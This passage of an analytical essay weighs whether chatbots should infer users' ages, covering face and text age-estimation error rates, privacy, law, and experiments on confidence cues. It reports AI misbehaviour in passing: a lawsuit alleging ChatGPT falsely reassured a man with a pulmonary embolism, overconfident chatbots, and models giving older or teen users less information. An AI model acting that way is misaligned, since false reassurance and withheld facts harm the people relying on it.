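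García still wants carers to adjust their speech in some ways. Shorter sentences and repetition can help older people follow instructions, while an exaggerated tone can make even a complex sentence sound condescending. This may explain why *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020), a review of 83 articles, found disagreement about whether elderspeak helps comprehension. Studies that counted short sentences as elderspeak were partly testing something different from studies of baby talk.

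For a chatbot, this means plain sentences are a fairly safe adjustment, but pet names are not. A sing-song voice is a concern only for voice assistants. García advises fitting the adjustment to the individual's hearing, memory and preferences, because people of the same age differ so much.

### How little an average says about one person

The pooled research on trust found that older adults were more trusting than young adults by 0.22 standard deviations. To see what that says about an individual, pick one person at random from each group. If trust follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the gap between the two people has an average of 0.22 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The older person is the more trusting of the pair with probability

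Φ(0.22 / √2) = Φ(0.156) ≈ 56%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A coin toss would give 50%.

A company would care more about unusually trusting people than about the average person. Suppose it wants to protect anyone as trusting as the top 10% of young adults. On the same assumptions, about 14% of older adults are that trusting. If the company has equal numbers of young and older users and protects only the older ones, 86% of the people it protects aren't that trusting. It also fails to protect 41% of the users who are, because they are young.

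Age is an even weaker guide to trust when the system has to guess it. If the system puts 20% of each group in the wrong category, the difference in trust between people it labels old and people it labels young shrinks from 0.22 to about 0.13 standard deviations. If one person is then picked at random from each labelled group, the one labelled old will be the more trusting about 54% of the time.

Some age differences are larger. In Goodman's experiment with synthetic voices, older adults were 0.84 standard deviations more willing to follow medical recommendations than younger adults. If you paired an older adult with a younger one at random, the older adult would be more willing about 72% of the time. For some purposes, the groups don't overlap at all. Every 15-year-old, however mature, is below the approved age for the drugs in the smoking test. Overlap between age groups is a strong argument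 against guessing how gullible someone is, but a much weaker one against using a known age when medical guidance depends on it.

### When a weak signal is enough

A weak signal that a user needs a safeguard can still justify it, by the same rule as for heeding an alarm. The safeguard is worthwhile when the chance that the user needs it is greater than 1/(1 + r), where r is the harm it prevents for someone who needs it, divided by the burden it places on someone who doesn't.

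In an invented example, 3% of people who seem old and 1% of everyone else are at risk of a dangerous drug interaction.

| Safeguard | r | Needed chance | People who seem old (3%) | Everyone else (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about other medicines | 1,000 | 0.1% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| A long checklist before the answer | 50 | 2% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| Refusal to answer | 10 | 9% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

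The guess about the user affects only the decision to use the checklist. The question is so little trouble that the assistant can ask everyone, and refusing would burden either group too much. This weakens the most appealing argument for guessing, that a minor precaution against a severe harm needs little evidence. The easier and more useful a precaution is, the less reason there is to limit it to people who seem vulnerable.

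Even mild safeguards have drawbacks, however. Users may tune out constant warnings, and a question that implies someone is senile is insulting, even if it takes only seconds to read. Because of these drawbacks, it can be worth having some evidence about the user before applying a mild safeguard.

The formula also helps explain why withholding facts is hard to justify. Suppose keeping a fact from someone who could use it is as bad as telling it to someone it would hurt. Then r is 1, and the chatbot should withhold the fact only if it is more likely than not to hurt this user, which a guess about age will almost never establish.

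### A medication question from someone who seems old

Suppose the person who asked about ibuprofen says it is for a sore knee and mentions a grandson and a blood pressure tablet. Taking ibuprofen with some blood pressure tablets can harm the kidneys, and the risk tends to be greater in old age. The chatbot should give the usual maximum dose, explain the interaction, and ask which tablet the person takes and whether they have kidney trouble.

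The tablet is a much better reason to ask those questions than the mention of a grandson, because a 40-year-old with kidney disease needs to be asked them too. If the answer depends on age, the chatbot can ask for the user's age and explain why. A user who seems old won't necessarily accept the advice without checking it. In the survey experiment by Cohn and colleagues, older people said they were more willing than younger people to check answers about medications.

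False reassurance may be more dangerous than a missing warning. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär describes a lawsuit by a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. He later entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. These are only allegations, but to guard against this kind of harm, users of any age need a chatbot to be candid about what it can't rule out. Yarza Navarro-Schär considers it an open question whether older users need different help in judging medical AI.

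### A distressing diagnosis

In the second case, someone pastes in a biopsy report that shows advanced cancer and asks what it means. The spelling and phrasing suggest a frightened person in their eighties. To be kind, a chatbot might explain the terms but leave out the prognosis.

An assistant has reason to go slowly with a survival figure, which can devastate someone reading alone at night. Good doctors often ask how much a patient wants to know before giving one, because a patient of any age may want every number or none. But the patient may have to decide within days whether to accept a harsh treatment, and can't decide well without knowing what it is likely to achieve.

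The chatbot can ask whether the person would like the outlook now or an explanation of the report first. Asking only when the report is serious would reveal that it is serious, so the chatbot could ask everyone who mentions a biopsy report, before reading it. If the person asks directly how long they have, the chatbot should answer, and say that the figures describe a group of past patients and can't predict one person's future. It can adjust its pace and warmth to the distress in the messages, which is better evidence than a guessed age, but it shouldn't imply that the outlook is better than it is. It can also suggest questions for the doctor.

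### A self-harm question from someone who may be 15

The third user asks how many painkillers would be dangerous. The account lists the user's age as 19, but the user has mentioned a maths test and a school bus. The user could be a teenager in crisis, a worried older sister or a student nurse.

A user's age matters less than it may seem when the subject is self-harm. OpenAI's guidelines list self-harm instructions among the harms a model can cause by doing what a user asks, and a suicidal 40-year-old needs protection from them too. Assistants should also tell users of any age that an overdose can be fatal even if the person feels well for the first day, so anyone who has taken too many tablets needs emergency help immediately. A chatbot that avoided the subject because the user might be 15 would withhold a fact that could save the user's life.

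The chatbot should ask whether the person has taken anything or is thinking about suicide, and give a crisis line. If missing a crisis is a thousand times as bad as showing a hotline to someone who doesn't need it, even a 0.1% chance of danger is enough to justify showing one. The chance for this message is surely higher, whatever the user's age. The possibility that the user is 15 can reasonably affect smaller choices, such as offering a youth helpline alongside the general one and suggesting that the user tell a parent or school nurse.

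The guess about age matters more when the user says the question is for a novel. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the scene, an adult writer loses help with the book, but a 15-year-old may be using fiction to describe a real plan. The chatbot can help with the character's feelings and leave out the doses. This protects the teenager, and the novelist loses little.

An assistant needs much stronger evidence before it brings in another person. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might involve the police if it couldn't reach the parent of a teenager in acute distress. A mistaken police visit can be frightening, and alerting a parent can make things worse if the parent is the reason for the distress. If missing a crisis is only four times as bad as a mistaken alert, the chance of danger has to exceed 20% to justify an alert. One ambiguous question may not make danger that likely, but a reply such as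 "the tablets are in front of me" would. If conversations on the account can trigger alerts, the chatbot should say so when the user asks whether anyone will find out.

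## What does adapting to inferred age cost in privacy and fairness?

Any system that guesses users' ages will restrict some adults and miss some minors. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its age inference catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The service then puts 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults in the teen version, so a third of the people there are adults, and leaves 1 million minors in the adult version.

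So many adults are wrongly flagged because the service has nine adults for every minor. On a tax service of the same size where only 2% of users were minors, the same system would flag 1.8 million minors and 4.9 million adults.

If the service lowers the score at which it flags an account, it catches more minors but also flags more adults. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread.

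| Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults in the teen version | Adults' share of the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1% | 2.7 million | 0.9 million | 11% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.0 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.5 million | 9.0 million | 49% |
| 99% | 27% | 0.1 million | 24.7 million | 71% |

Going from 90% to 95% restricts nine more adults for each extra minor caught. Going from 95% to 99% restricts about 39.

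The service also needs a rule for users whose age it can't infer yet. If 10 million new accounts have the same mix of ages, starting them all in the teen version protects 1 million minors from the first day but restricts 9 million adults until the system has more data on them or they prove their age.

### Guessing age from a face

ChatGPT can ask for a selfie when an adult appeals, so errors in judging faces matter as well as errors in judging behaviour. The best public evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested age-estimation programs on about eleven million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. An August 2025 update covers 33 programs, none of them from Persona, the company that checks ages for ChatGPT.

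On the immigration office photos, a program from the company Regula misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by 2.2 years on average, and one from Viante by 5.0 years. Because of such errors, a website for over-18s may admit people by face alone only if they look at least 25, and ask everyone else for other proof. The next table shows the results of different cut-offs for Regula's program and the newest of three from Yoti.

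| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors who pass (Regula) | Adults asked for proof (Regula) | Minors who pass (Yoti) | Adults asked for proof (Yoti) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 0.1% | 21.6% |

The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so with a cut-off of 25, even a program that estimated every age correctly would ask 13% of adults for proof. Most of the inconvenience therefore comes from the safety margin, and young adults bear most of it.

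The figures for minors hide large differences between groups. With Regula's program and a cut-off of 25, only 0.1% of 14-year-olds pass as adults, compared with 2.4% of 17-year-olds. Sex and region of birth matter too, as these results for 17-year-olds show:

| 17-year-olds who pass as 25 or over | Regula | Innovatrics (newer program) | Yoti (newest program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls born in East Africa | 7% | 17% | 11% |
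| Girls born in East Asia | 1.3% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Girls born in Eastern Europe | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Boys born in East Africa | 0.3% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Boys born in East Asia | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Boys born in Eastern Europe | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Some of these percentages are uncertain by several points, but the gaps between girls and boys born in East Africa are too large to be noise. A few other programs make more mistakes with boys. If a program overestimates the age of girls from one region, more of them lose the protections meant for minors. The same bias probably means that fewer young women from that region are asked for ID.

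These results don't isolate the effect of skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and chose not to estimate skin tone from the photos, partly because programs may also respond to features such as jaws and cheekbones. The gaps may be narrowing. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic disparities were smaller among the programs added by May 2026 and that Innovatrics had cut its average error for people born in East Africa to less than 3.5 years.

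Taking another selfie won't always correct a mistake. Hanaoka and colleagues also ran the programs on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over more than two decades. The six programs in the original test overestimated Kalina's age by around five years, often for the whole period. An adult who looks young to a program may likewise fail repeatedly and then need a document.

### Guessing age from a conversation

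Chatbot companies have much more information about a user than a face provides, but age still isn't easy to guess from it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had the language model Llama 3.3 choose one of four age brackets for each person.

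| Actual age | People | Put in the right bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| 45 and over | 59 | 0% |

The model's guesses work out at about 52% correct overall, compared with 40% for always guessing 25–34. The model associated contemporary interests with youth, so it placed people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger brackets. A company using such a model to find older users who needed extra safeguards would have missed all of them here.

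ChatGPT's age prediction may do better because it has a stated age and times of use, and because separating minors from adults is a different task from sorting adults into brackets. The study included no minors, people over 45 made up less than 6% of its sample, and it used Llama 3.3, an old model by late 2026 standards.

Newer models differ widely in how well they recognise a teenager's writing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to decide whether the author of a text was 17, 28 or 45. The author was 17. Claude Fable 5 was right in 33 of 36 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. The weaker models seemed to treat formal, cautious phrasing as a sign of an older author. All the trials used the same teenager's answer, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for teenagers in general, but they illustrate how an articulate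 17-year-old could lose age-based protections.

People find the task hard too. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 adults read 40 deliberately difficult conversations and judged whether the user was a minor. They were right 73% of the time overall but only 55% on borderline cases, which is little better than chance.

There is reason to doubt much higher published accuracies. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported inferring a user's age, gender, education and social status from a language model's internal activity with 94% to 98% accuracy. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that language models had written the test conversations while playing users with those traits. A simple baseline given only the invented users' words scored 91% to 98%. When the baseline was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, its accuracy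 fell to between 76% and 90%. Real people don't write to make their age obvious, so accuracy on their conversations is likely to be lower still.

### Adults in ChatGPT's teen version

OpenAI's launch post and help page give no error rates for age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers were given teen restrictions, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics could be causing the errors. Some users said they would rather cancel than send a selfie.

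These complaints show that the error happens but not how often. A service with 90 million adult users that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of them would still give 90,000 people reason to complain. Teenagers placed in the adult version have no such reason, so complaints are a biased guide to which error is more common. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, described earlier, accounts posing as 13-year-olds stayed in the adult version for a week.

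OpenAI could estimate both error rates by asking a random sample of users to verify their age and comparing the results with its predictions. It would need to count refusals separately, since people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

### What users give up in privacy

A system that looks for minors by their behaviour has to analyse adults' behaviour too. The invented service would have to profile 90 million adults to find 10 million minors. It would also have to keep profiling them, because a new account reveals little and predictions can change. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it, so an adult can end the profiling by giving Persona a selfie or an ID. Adults whose accounts don't offer verification can only email OpenAI to object.

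Systems can reduce monitoring by estimating age only when someone makes a risky request. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* treats identifying risky requests as a separate decision, which has its own errors. If the system doesn't recognise a risky request, it never considers the user's age, however well it can estimate it.

A chat history that contains clues to someone's age also contains clues to other traits they haven't disclosed. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85% of first guesses correct. Zaman and Garimella found that this works on private chats even after explicit statements of such traits were removed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false matches, Llama 3.3 scored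 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.26 and 0.52 for always choosing the most common answer.

When the model guessed a person's gender or country correctly, it usually needed 5% of their history or less, but it typically needed 70% to reach a stable correct guess about age. A company that stores long histories to estimate age therefore keeps more than enough data to infer other traits, often more easily. Zaman and Garimella also had the model predict religion, education, income and voting preference for a smaller group of 212 Indian users, with mixed success.

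A person loses privacy when their profile is accurate, but wrong guesses can be harmful as well. The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and about half of the Pakistani users as American or British. Misclassified users may get a service designed for someone else and never learn why.

An adult who appeals an inferred age has to give an outside company more sensitive information than the chatbot had before. OpenAI says that it never receives the user's selfie or ID and that Persona, its verification company, deletes them within seven days. Users may cover the ID number, but their name, photo and date of birth must be visible.

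Public accounts differ on what OpenAI gets back from Persona. TechRadar reported after the January 2026 launch that Persona returned only a yes or no. According to OpenAI's later help page, the company receives and stores a date of birth or an age prediction. Either the process changed or the earlier description was incomplete. OpenAI would need only a yes or no to lift the restrictions.

Deleting files quickly greatly reduces what a thief can take. If all 4.5 million wrongly flagged adults in the invented service appealed, evenly spread over a year, deletion after seven days would leave about 86,000 people's files in the system at any time. Without deletion, the system would hold files on all 4.5 million by the end of the year.

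In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers had compromised a customer support contractor and might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos, which the contractor used to review appeals about age. Face estimation can avoid most of the risk of such a breach because, as Hanaoka and colleagues note, a program can estimate age without anyone storing the photo.

The age estimate stays on the account, where it can be used to protect or exploit the user. An "under 18" label can protect someone. For example, OpenAI shows no advertising to accounts in the teen version. But a label such as "probably over 75 and easily persuaded" would help a fraudster choose victims, and an advertiser could use it to sell worthless supplements. Criminals have paid for similar information. In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to resolve a US criminal charge, after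 the Justice Department accused it of selling millions of people's data to fraudsters who targeted older Americans.

An assistant can often avoid creating such a label. If someone seems confused about a dose, the assistant can explain the dose again without recording that the person is confused. A permanent label is harder to justify, especially since the confusion may come from a fever that passes in two days.

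### Three complaints about fairness

Critics of age inference can object that the system misjudges age more often for some groups, that it treats people differently even when it guesses their age correctly, or that it gives worse service to the people it is supposed to protect. Each problem can exist without the others, and more accurate guesses solve only the first.

**Unequal errors.** The NIST results for East African girls are a clear example of unequal error rates. Better training data and testing can shrink such gaps, but equal error rates don't make a flag equally reliable for everyone. Suppose a system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults in each of two countries. If 20% of users in the first country are minors, 18% of the people flagged there will be adults. If 5% of users in the second country are minors, 51% will be. Flagged adults in the second country aren't responsible for this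 difference, so the company should be readier to believe their appeals.

**Unequal treatment after a correct guess.** Even a system that always inferred age correctly would restrict a sensible 17-year-old and leave a reckless 18-year-old alone. A decent defence of this for minors is that everyone is 17 for a year, so a rule about 17-year-olds restricts everyone equally over a lifetime. Laws on alcohol and voting rely on similar reasoning.

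The defence is weaker for older people. If a company starts giving vaguer medical answers to 80-year-olds, someone who is already 80 had no corresponding advantage when younger and may not live to see the policy withdrawn. The case for treating older users as a group is also weaker, because their levels of trust in machines overlap so much with those of younger people.

Teenagers give up some privacy and some features in exchange for safety, so they lose out if the safety features don't work. In tests Fowler describes, talk of self-harm on new accounts triggered no alert to the linked parents.

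This doesn't prove that the teen version is worse than the adult one, because the testers didn't compare the two. Earlier experiments come closer to that comparison because they gave models the same question from different users. Kearney and colleagues found that models were less likely to advise older people to see a doctor, and Yousefi and colleagues found that most models gave 16-year-old personas less information about drugs for quitting smoking. A company could estimate every user's age correctly and still make both mistakes. It would find them only by comparing the answers each group receives.

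### What data protection and discrimination law require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferences as well as facts that people supply. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments about someone, and in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can qualify for the stricter rules on sensitive data. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt for the view that the GDPR gives people almost no protection against inferred data, which is too strong given these rulings.

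A company that infers users' ages in the EU needs a legal basis for doing so. It must tell users about the profiling, use no more data than it needs, keep the data no longer than necessary, and not reuse them for an incompatible purpose, such as selling investments to people it thinks are confused. Users can ask to see and correct their data, and can often object to the profiling. But an inferred age is harder to correct than a recorded date of birth, because a user can hardly show that a "62% chance of being under 18" is wrong as a statement of probability.

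The GDPR lists health as a sensitive trait, but not age. Recording that someone is probably 80 is therefore easier to justify legally than recording that they probably have dementia, which would normally require explicit consent or another narrow exception.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing access to romantic role-play probably doesn't count as such an effect, but losing an account with years of work in it might. Under the regulation, children deserve special protection, so a company can't assume that doing nothing is legally safe.

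The United States has no equivalent federal law covering consumer data in general, although several states have privacy laws of their own.

Age discrimination law covers chatbots less often than people may expect. EU legislation bans age discrimination mainly in employment. In the US, the main federal law protects workers aged 40 and over, while others cover credit and programmes that receive federal money. A chatbot company that gave 80-year-olds vaguer answers about their medicines would probably not break those laws, but a federally funded hospital using the same chatbot with patients might. Britain's Equality Act covers services in general, though there it protects only adults from age discrimination. It allows different treatment if this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A company could easily defend asking older customers about falls on that ground, but it would struggle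 to defend hiding a side effect from them.

### Treating everyone alike also has victims

Defenders of age inference can reply that giving everyone the same version also harms some groups more than others. If the invented service gave everyone the adult version, adults would lose nothing, but all 10 million minors would go unprotected. If it gave everyone the teen version, 90 million adults would face restrictions they didn't need.

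This reply is right that equal treatment isn't automatically fair. Whether it justifies guessing depends on the size of the harms. Let B be the harm that the teen version prevents for an average minor, R the harm to an adult wrongly placed in it (including the trouble and risk of an appeal), and P the privacy harm of profiling one account. Compared with giving everyone the adult version, guessing is worthwhile if

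9B > 4.5R + 100P

with the numbers in millions of people, or B > 0.5R + 11P for each minor. If profiling does little harm and the teen version prevents serious harm, the service should guess.

But that comparison flatters age inference, because many minors give their real age when they sign up. Suppose 7 million of the 10 million do, and the service puts them in the teen version without any guessing. The system then has 93 million accounts left to profile, and catches 2.7 million of the 3 million remaining minors. Guessing is now worthwhile only if

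2.7B > 4.5R + 93P

or B > 1.7R + 34P. Each extra minor the system protects has to justify more than three times as much harm to adults' access and to users' privacy as before. The minors who lied about their age may also be the ones most determined to get around the restrictions, in which case B is smaller for them than for the others. Or they may be the ones taking the greatest risks, in which case it is larger.

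## Can assistants support good judgment without guessing age?

An assistant doesn't need to know how old people are to help them judge its advice. It can give everyone better cues, respond to how each person treats its advice, add checks when a question is risky, or let users choose their own protections. Experiments on cues are the most common, but few involve older people or teenagers.

### Better cues for everyone

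*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial for older users. The participants, 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over, saw screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about travel or services and one about poor sleep and tiredness. A randomly chosen half saw only the answers. The rest saw the same answers with source labels and a short note underneath, which warned that the answer might be incomplete and recommended checking authoritative sources or asking a professional.

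| Measure | Answers only | Answers with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1–7) | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Comprehension (0–8) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Opened optional source information | 27% | 42% |

The cues raised people's intention to check by about half a standard deviation without making the answers harder to understand. They affected people with weak and strong digital skills about equally, so a designer wouldn't need to know each user's skill level.

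Yu and colleagues recorded only one behaviour, opening the source information. After adjustment for education and other differences between the groups, the gap in that behaviour could be due to chance. Opening a panel also takes much less effort than phoning a pharmacist.

All the answers were correct, so the trial can't show whether the cues help people tell good answers from bad ones. Yu and colleagues report an improvement in a "trust calibration index", but the index is just the intention to rely minus the intention to check, with both put on the same scale. Someone who wanted to check every correct answer would do well on it.

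The trial also can't separate the effect of the note from that of the labels, which had generic names like "authoritative source A" and pointed to no real source. Such labels would mislead users of a real chatbot, and they might make a false answer more believable while the note made it less so.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 adults with an average age of 41 assessed eight claims with an AI's help. They could open two evidence documents without leaving the page, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that the paper cites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

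Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change that sensitivity. But everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants' task was also to assess claims, while someone asking a chatbot about dinner may not open any evidence.

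A confidence label takes less effort to read than a document. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 adults with an average age of 29 solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles.

For eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was accurate, showing high confidence in correct advice or low confidence in wrong advice. It was misleading for seven puzzles and showed medium confidence for the other five. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was accurate, but by only 2 points when it was misleading. Misleading labels led people both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice.

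The 20-point gain exaggerates what confidence labels can do, because a good label in this experiment showed whether the advice was right. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the gap may come from differences between the puzzles. But the experiment does show that people readily follow unreliable labels. Apart from those marking medium confidence, the labels were a good guide only 8 times in 15, little better than chance.

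Users can't be expected to notice when an AI is overconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised this. The over-reliance rate was 41% among participants with the overconfident AI, compared with 28% among those whose AI expressed suitable confidence.

A company should therefore test whether its chatbot's stated confidence matches its accuracy before showing that confidence to users. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which Google's Gemini played Pictionary badly and overestimated how well it was doing. The researchers still suggest asking chatbots how confident they are, because low stated confidence is a useful warning. High confidence is less informative if a chatbot expresses it about nearly everything.

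### Explaining how a system works

Telling people how often a system makes mistakes doesn't necessarily help them catch those mistakes. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people with an average age of 20 looked for mines in sonar images. An aid marked possible mines, with a false alarm rate of 12% in one block of images and 24% in another. Participants who knew these rates trusted the aid more, and their willingness to report a mine changed less between blocks, but they were no better at detecting mines. The aid wasn't much use to either group, since participants were right about 82% of the time with it and 84% in a later block without it.

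Showing a system's reasoning may help people accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 193 people (average age 21) choose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions. The system was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Some participants saw its scores for each vehicle, and others also saw how it had calculated them.

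Participants rejected correct advice more often from the less reliable system than from the more reliable one, but not when they could see the calculations. With the more reliable system, participants rejected wrong advice 65% of the time when they saw the calculations and 67% when they didn't. Seeing the calculations also sped up correct decisions by about 4.5 seconds on average. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the calculations less closely when the system was usually right.

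The timing and content of an explanation may matter too. In one experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 undergraduates steered a simulated ship away from collisions after learning that their automated aid took navigation rules into account. They followed its correct advice to turn 72% of the time, compared with 66% for students in an earlier study, and its wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85%. However, the aid in the earlier study had ignored those rules, so the explanation may not fully account for these differences.

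In a second experiment with 56 students, displaying the aid's confidence made no significant difference. The aid was always right on the easiest problems and wrong on 41% of the hardest, but its displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%, which gave students little idea of how much its reliability varied.

Most of these participants were students, so the results may not apply to a 75-year-old. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, tested explanations on 140 older adults. Participants watched illustrated scenes in which a home voice assistant gave a man called Arthur a reminder or an emergency alert and explained why. Some explanations cited Arthur's past conversations, others current sensor readings.

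Participants responded especially well to sensor readings in emergencies, but they preferred a warm manner whichever evidence the assistant cited. That preference could mislead them, since warmth doesn't make an alert more likely to be right. Participants didn't have to act on the alerts, so Mathur and colleagues measured how they felt about the explanations, not whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

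In the truck experiment, explaining the scanner's errors made older people depend on it less, but only for the first block of trucks. If a chatbot explains its weaknesses only at sign-up, the effect may also wear off. None of these experiments on cues and explanations tested teenagers as a group.

### Responding to how someone treats advice

An assistant could show its cues only to people who seem to trust it too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with adults answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and decided whether to change their answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

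Trust affected which diagnoses doctors accepted. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across the experiments, this reduced wrong reliance decisions at those moments by up to 38%. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used the language model Llama 3.1 to help 60 people with the science questions:

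| When the person and the AI disagreed | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final answers, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58% | 68% |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the explanations could change people's later trust, so the people who reached very high or low trust may have differed between the two versions. But in the experiments that combined both kinds of explanation with a simulated AI, accuracy also improved across all disagreements, a comparison that avoids this problem.

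Constantly showing doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate, perhaps because the explanations also made wrong diagnoses sound plausible. This complicates the idea of giving everyone the same cues, since a cue that helps at one moment can be useless or harmful at another.

A simpler adaptation, making people wait ten seconds before their final decision when their trust was high, also reduced over-reliance on the AI for the science questions. Displaying "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when trust was low didn't help, and the message was dishonest because the AI did no extra thinking.

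These experiments didn't require profiling, because participants rated their own trust after every problem. Few people would put up with that in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason instead tried to infer trust from signals in the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their methods scored above 0.5 out of 1 at detecting high or low trust.

Even those methods depended on knowing whether the AI's advice had been right, and a chatbot often gets no such feedback. A company might do better by collecting more data, but it would then build a profile of how easily each user is persuaded. It could avoid this by having the assistant use only the current conversation and keep no trust score afterwards.

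An assistant should also be candid with every user about why its answer might be wrong, not only with those who trust it too much. A sceptical user who sees only supporting reasons gets a one-sided case. The assistant could make the reasons for and against its answer available to everyone and adapt only which it shows first.

These results are promising for adults, but they provide little evidence about teenagers. The science participants had at least an undergraduate degree, and the others were doctors.

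### Extra checks for risky questions

An assistant can also decide how careful to be based on the question alone. Before advising anyone on a dose, it could ask what other medicines they take and check the dose against a reliable source. Before helping anyone with an urgent payment, it could suggest phoning the recipient on a number the user already has.

In a hypothetical example, people ask an assistant 1,000 questions about doses, and it gets 20 answers wrong. A second check catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the right answers. Checking everyone's answers would therefore catch 14 errors and wrongly flag 49 right answers.

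Suppose the assistant checks only the answers of people it guesses are over 65. A quarter of the questions come from people over 65, and the system correctly identifies 70% of them but also misidentifies 10% of younger people as over 65. It checks 250 of the 1,000 answers, catches three or four errors and wrongly questions about 12 correct answers. If errors are equally common at all ages, checking this quarter of the answers catches a quarter of the errors, the same as choosing people at random.

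Guessing age works better if errors harm older people more. If each error did three times as much harm to someone over 65, the age-based check would prevent 40% as much harm as checking everyone, with 25% as many interruptions. That could be worthwhile if checks were very burdensome, but a quick question about other medicines is not very burdensome.

The best evidence for tailoring precautions to the subject comes from research on warnings. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with cards that described specific chatbot risks. In an experiment with 500 people, the cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health risks reduced it more than general ones did.

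People who understood AI less were more trusting when they saw only the disclaimer. The warning cards reduced their trust more, without anyone having to identify them. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and those who disliked analytical thinking became less confident. Zhou and colleagues also found that participants still preferred chatbots to web search for emotional companionship, so a warning about medical facts may do little for someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort.

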